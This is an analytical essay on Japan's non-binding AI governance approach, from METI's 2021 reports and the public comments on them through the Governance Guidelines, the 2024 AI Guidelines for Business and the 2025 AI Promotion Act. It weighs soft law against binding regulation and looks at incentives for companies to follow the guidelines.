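METI grouped the main points from the 18 submissions under 14 headings. It did not report how many people held each view, so readers cannot tell which side had more support. Several commenters agreed with the non-binding approach. One thought it valuable for Japan to pursue this approach to keep governance centred on regulation from becoming the international trend. Another wanted Japan to rely on existing law, with non-binding guidelines for any issues specific to AI.

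Others disagreed. One asked METI to make the guidelines binding. Another argued that companies needed concrete indicators to know whether they had achieved the AI principles, and should accept the resulting burden. METI replied that after publishing the guidelines, it would consider ways to make them more effective. This addressed the worry that companies might ignore the guidelines, but not the argument for making them binding.

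One commenter was concerned that profiling could lead to discrimination, and another asked METI to consult minorities and experts on eliminating discrimination. METI pointed to the members it had added for Ver. 1.1, but listed none of them as representing a minority or anti-discrimination organisation.

The software industry association BSA (2021), whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, supported the finding that binding horizontal requirements were unnecessary "at this stage". Its support is not entirely independent, since an executive of Microsoft Japan sat on the Expert Group. BSA accepted that Japan might eventually need binding rules, but wanted any new regulations to focus on applications that pose high risks to the public and to place each duty on the company best able to reduce the risk. It also wanted existing laws to keep protecting consumers in areas such as credit, housing,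 employment and health.

Critics continued to call for binding law after Ver. 1.1. Sanbe argued in 2023 that a system of soft law alone was impossible, because existing statutes apply to AI even if it is unclear how. He thought the government should examine those statutes, starting with high-priority fields, because leaving the task to individual companies would take each of them a great deal of time and money. He also favoured laws similar to those of the EU and the United States, which he thought would make exports and investment easier. The Expert Groups also wanted international harmonization but hoped to achieve it through standards and dialogue.

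James Wright's *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023) made a more fundamental criticism, arguing that the country's approach to AI ethics up to 2023 amounted to "ethics-washing on a national scale". In Wright's view, the government had promoted progressive principles without ways to enforce them, and had treated harm from AI as a future problem while neglecting existing discrimination.

Wright drew on official documents and interviews with three experts who helped draft Japan's AI principles. Soft law appears to have been partly a compromise, since one of the experts said that computer scientists and legal scholars had disagreed about whether humans could control future AI, and that the drafters chose an abstract, soft-law text both sides could accept.

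Wright's evidence is stronger on how officials wrote the principles than on how companies behaved afterwards, and METI's AI reports are only a small part of his study. The Expert Groups agreed with him that adopting an AI policy does not in itself make a company act on AI principles, and this was one of their reasons for proposing more practical guidance.

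## The non-binding guidelines the reports proposed and what Japan did next

The Expert Groups proposed an intermediate guideline, instead of binding horizontal rules, to help companies turn AI principles into internal rules. The evidence that companies needed one was plausible but thin. METI reported in Ver. 1.1 that members of an industry group for AI businesses had tried to write the principles into their own operating rules and concluded that they needed practical guidance in between. METI did not name the group or explain where its members got stuck, but the difficulty is easy to imagine, since a principle does not specify who in the company should test a model or who can delay its release.

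Other guidelines already existed, but the Expert Group thought they were hard to apply inside a company because they usually arranged their advice by principle. They also gave too little help with assessing risk. A company new to AI might feel obliged to act on every item, or become so worried that it used AI less than it could.

### The design of the guideline

Some of the people METI consulted feared that the guideline would become a checklist. They expected to have to treat it as an obligation in practice, even if it was labelled non-binding, and to bear the administrative cost. The Expert Group therefore wanted a guideline about processes and organisation that would offer good practices for beginners, help companies explain their AI to consumers, and serve as a benchmark of trustworthiness in dealings between companies. The group also wanted it to avoid assuming a particular level of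 experience with AI, applying in the same way to every company, or stopping leading companies from trying something new.

The benchmark matters because one company rarely builds and runs an AI system alone. Customers sometimes ask a developer to guarantee or quantify the quality of its AI, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its results. With a shared guideline, a customer could also look at how the developer manages risk.

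These aims conflict to some extent. A customer can compare two suppliers only by applying the same criteria to both, but the Expert Group wanted each company to adapt the guideline to its own situation. The group also wanted the government to evaluate objectively whether companies met the guideline, so that the public would trust those that did. Objective evaluation would be hard without fixed criteria, and those would resemble a checklist.

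The group outlined three parts:

- **Foundations:** raising awareness of AI governance throughout the company and improving employees' knowledge of AI.
- **Development or introduction of AI:** adopting principles, setting up a management framework and a risk management process, and deciding how staff should pass problems up to their superiors.
- **Operation:** monitoring, internal audits, external evaluation, relations with stakeholders, and improvement.

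METI reported an argument about suppliers to show why the same guidance would not suit every company. A supplier may deliver an AI product that meets its business customer's requirements, and the customer may then operate it in a way that harms other people. According to this argument, expecting the supplier to avoid such risks would be "too harsh". Some people made a similar objection to a question in the EU's assessment list about a system's effects on society and democracy. They thought a supplier could not answer it because the effects depend on what its customers do. METI noted that the list was voluntary, so a supplier could presumably skip the question.

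It is reasonable not to hold suppliers responsible for everything their customers do. But a supplier may understand its product's weaknesses better than the customer does, and it can warn the customer or decline the sale.

### Why a company would follow it

The Expert Group acknowledged that companies might not have enough incentive to use a non-binding guideline. It suggested publicizing the guideline's value to business or linking its use to benefits. For example, a company that respected AI principles could receive extra points when bidding to supply AI systems to the government. The group also suggested surveys to find out how many companies used the guideline and, if few did, why.

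The procurement idea is the most promising of these because it offers companies a chance to win contracts. However, it would mainly influence companies that sell AI to the government, and a bank that uses AI to screen its own customers would gain little from it. Surveys give companies no direct reason to follow the guideline, though METI could learn from them that the guideline had failed.

Members had raised the problem before METI published the guideline. According to METI's *第1回 AI原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会 議事概要* (2021), the minutes of a meeting on 11 May 2021, they called for ways to make the guideline effective and for more work on incentives. Two months later, Ver. 1.1 listed incentives among future issues.

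### The Governance Guidelines of 2021 and 2022

METI published its *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.0* (2021) on the same day as Ver. 1.1 of the *AI Governance in Japan* report. After a public consultation, it issued Ver. 1.1 of the guidelines on 28 January 2022. Both versions of the guidelines contain "action targets" for companies that develop or operate AI, or supply data for it. The targets follow the cycle of agile governance, from analysing risks to evaluating results and starting again. Invented examples, which companies are free to ignore or adapt, show how companies of different sizes might meet each target.

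Several targets allow a company to do less if it can justify doing so. For instance, a company that considers the possible harm from its AI minor may decide not to set governance goals, but should be ready to explain that decision to its stakeholders. This approach is closer to the "comply or explain" of corporate governance codes than to the "comply and explain" that the Governance Innovation study group had proposed.

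Action Target 3-1, on "gap analysis", shows how the method works. Suppose a bank has adopted fairness as a goal for its loan-screening model. It would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It looks for a gap between the goal and the model's actual behaviour. It might find that the model rejects women more often than men with similar finances.
2. It evaluates the harm this causes, considering how severe it is, how many people it affects and how often it occurs.
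3. It decides whether the harm is acceptable.
4. If not, it reconsiders how to develop or operate the model.

The bank should build this process into suitable stages, such as design, development, and before and after the model goes into use. People not directly involved in developing or operating the model should take part. In METI's example of a small company, the chief technology officer reviews the results at a meeting that includes staff from outside development. In an example of a larger company, an ethics committee reviews every project.

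This is much more concrete than a principle of fairness, and involving people from outside the project is a sensible safeguard. But METI set no threshold for acceptable harm, so two banks could find the same gap and reach opposite decisions. METI also warned that it "would not be appropriate" to stop developing or providing AI merely because a gap existed. Rejected applicants have no guaranteed say in the decision. Under another target, companies should consider consulting outside stakeholders and be ready to explain if they do not.

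METI returned to the supplier's problem in another invented example. A developer's contracts make its customers responsible for most accidents in operation, but the developer could still end up in a dispute. Near the end of one project, it notices a risk in how the customer plans to operate the system and has to pay part of the cost of redesigning it. On later projects, it shares its gap analysis with customers early. This approach is better than simply excusing the supplier because it gives the supplier a commercial incentive to consider how customers will use its product. That incentive is weaker when the people at risk have no practical way to complain or sue.

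### The comments on the guidelines

METI received 12 submissions on the first version between July and September 2021. One commenter asked what companies would gain by following non-binding guidelines and what they would lose by not following them. The commenter feared that without an answer, nobody might consult the guidelines. METI replied in January 2022 that it was important to manage AI's risks and increase its benefits, that the guidelines supported this work, and that it would keep studying incentives. It did not name a specific benefit or penalty.

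Another commenter thought non-binding guidelines would have little effect and wanted METI to state that parts of them might become binding. The commenter proposed adding "at present" to the sentence saying that the guidelines had no legal force, and also wanted third parties to monitor companies and certify them according to their efforts. METI answered that it did not rule out regulation in particular sectors, and quoted its 2021 conclusion about horizontal requirements. It did not respond to the certification proposal, and did not add "at present" when it revised the guidelines.

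METI did make some changes. It added non-governmental organisations and labour unions to the stakeholders companies should consider consulting. It also narrowed the definitions of developers and operators to those acting "as a business", after commenters pointed out that the original definitions did not account for researchers and open-source communities.

Several other commenters asked for more detail on when harm counts as "minor", which areas are "socially sensitive", what counts as an incident, and how the method would work in a particular field such as cars. METI mostly declined to specify. It said that companies were better placed to judge their own risks, and that it avoided examples from particular fields because the guidelines applied across sectors. These are fair reasons, but they suggest that the guidelines only partly solved the problem they were meant to address, which was that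 companies found the principles too abstract. Some companies still found parts of the guidance too abstract.

### The AI Guidelines for Business

In April 2024, METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) merged the Governance Guidelines and MIC's earlier guidelines on developing and using AI into the AI Guidelines for Business, which are also non-binding. METI official Yusuke Iino (2024) explained in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* that the main text covers aims and what companies should do, while the annexes cover how to do it. The guidelines have separate sections for developers, providers and business users of AI.

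Much of the 2021 approach survives in the annexes. Annex 2 is based on the action targets of the Governance Guidelines, with new examples on generative AI. The main text includes extra guidance for companies dealing with the most advanced systems, taken from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort to agree on principles for such systems. This is a substantial addition because the Expert Groups had not discussed general-purpose models separately.

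The Expert Group had advised against making the guideline work as a checklist, amid fears in 2021 that companies would feel forced to do everything on it. The new guidelines nevertheless have a checklist in Annex 7, with a worksheet that companies are supposed to adapt to their own business. The electronics industry association JEITA wanted the ministries to stress that companies should read the guidelines first and then draw up their own checklists. Commenters worried that companies might otherwise do only what was on the list.

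The best evidence that companies used the 2022 Governance Guidelines is in Annex 2, which describes how five companies based their AI governance on them and covers the points where many companies have difficulty. But five cases chosen for publication cannot show how many companies knew of the guidelines, or whether following them reduced harm. The surveys that the Expert Group suggested would be more useful for measuring awareness.

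The question of incentives came up again when MIC and METI consulted on the draft AI Guidelines for Business from 20 January to 19 February 2024. They received 441 comments from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals. According to the ministries' *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方*, business groups including Keidanren wanted the guidelines to make clear how companies would benefit from following them. The ministries replied only that they would bear the comment in mind for future revisions.

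Another commenter argued that Japanese companies tend to treat guidelines as duties in practice, while foreign companies tend to feel no obligation to follow them. The 2021 reports had not considered this problem in any depth. If the commenter is right, guidelines may put careful domestic companies at a disadvantage and have the least effect on foreign developers, whose generative AI is widely used in Japan. The commenter offered no data and proposed making the guidelines more flexible rather than binding.

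Opinion on binding rules remained divided. Supporters of soft law included not only Google, Microsoft Japan and JEITA but also the Japan Association of Consumer Affairs Specialists, whose president had sat on the second Expert Group. Others wanted a law. The Osaka branch of the Buraku Liberation League, which represents people who face discrimination because of their descent from outcast communities, was concerned about bias in AI for recruitment. It wanted people to be able to demand information and explanations from companies, and victims to have stronger remedies.

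The ministries have continued to update the guidelines. They released Ver. 1.2 on 31 March 2026, according to the OECD's web page *我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver.1.1*, which also summarises later Japanese policies. Ver. 1.2 still relies on companies to recognise risks and take voluntary measures.

The page also describes a 2025 guideline on the government's own use of generative AI. Each ministry must appoint a chief AI officer, assess the risks of its systems and use check sheets when buying them. The guideline addresses the lack of rules for government use, a gap the Expert Groups had acknowledged. It also uses public procurement to influence suppliers by checking what ministries buy, whereas the Expert Group's idea was to reward companies for respecting AI principles more generally.

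### The study group and the AI Promotion Act

By early 2024 a project team in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had published a proposal for a basic law on responsible AI. The government then set up a study group on the legal system for AI, which released a draft interim report in December 2024. The draft favoured a limited law. It proposed combining legislation with soft law, respecting companies' autonomy, and regulating by law only where voluntary efforts were unlikely to be enough.

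The draft's proposals included stronger central coordination of AI policy, a national strategy, and government investigations of serious incidents. These help explain why the group wanted legislation, since they are mostly tasks for the state that guidelines for companies could not accomplish. The OECD also attributes the resulting policy to Japan's slow development of AI and public worry about its risks.

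Unlike the Expert Groups, the study group listed examples of AI risks alongside the main laws that applied to each. The draft listed no law for two of the risks: harmful interactions between people and AI, and the loss of control over a future general AI. JEITA thought any new legislation should focus on such gaps. After a comment from a member of the public, the government added the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention to the entry on harmful interactions. That act is relevant to the harm, but it was not written to govern chatbot design.

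The consultation on the draft drew 4,557 comments, of which 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals. According to the Cabinet Office's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), a main theme among individuals was that existing laws and guidelines were insufficient and that Japan needed regulation with penalties. Many were concerned about copyright and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). The comments show strong demand for binding rules among people who felt affected by generative AI, but people who respond to consultations are not a representative sample of the public.

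The government responded to the calls for penalties mainly by promising more guidance. It added that it would consider guidelines for developers on reducing inappropriate outputs and disclosing information about their systems' risks. It also pointed out that criminal law and other statutes already covered misuse of AI. But the report left room for further rules on AI likely to cause serious problems for people's basic rights.

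Businesses disagreed about how far to rely on voluntary action. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, argued that penalties could discourage innovation and that duties without penalties would be enough. JEITA questioned the draft's premise that Japanese companies take legal compliance seriously, because foreign companies provide much of the generative AI used in Japan. SoftBank wanted the same regulation for domestic and foreign companies, because otherwise those willing to exploit grey areas might gain an advantage.

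In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, the country's first law specifically about AI. Its main purpose is to promote AI research, development and use. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures, but the Act has no penalties for those that don't. Under Article 16, the government can analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Article 13 calls for guidelines in line with international norms, and the government issued these guidelines in December 2025.

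The Act is binding and applies across sectors, so Japan no longer relies on soft law alone for its horizontal AI policy. But it does not require companies to test their models for bias, keep records or meet a standard of accuracy. Japan's position on binding horizontal requirements is therefore much the same as in 2021. The main change is that the government now has a statutory basis for issuing guidelines, investigating harm and expecting companies to cooperate. A company that ignores the government's advice may damage its reputation, but it faces no fine under the Act.
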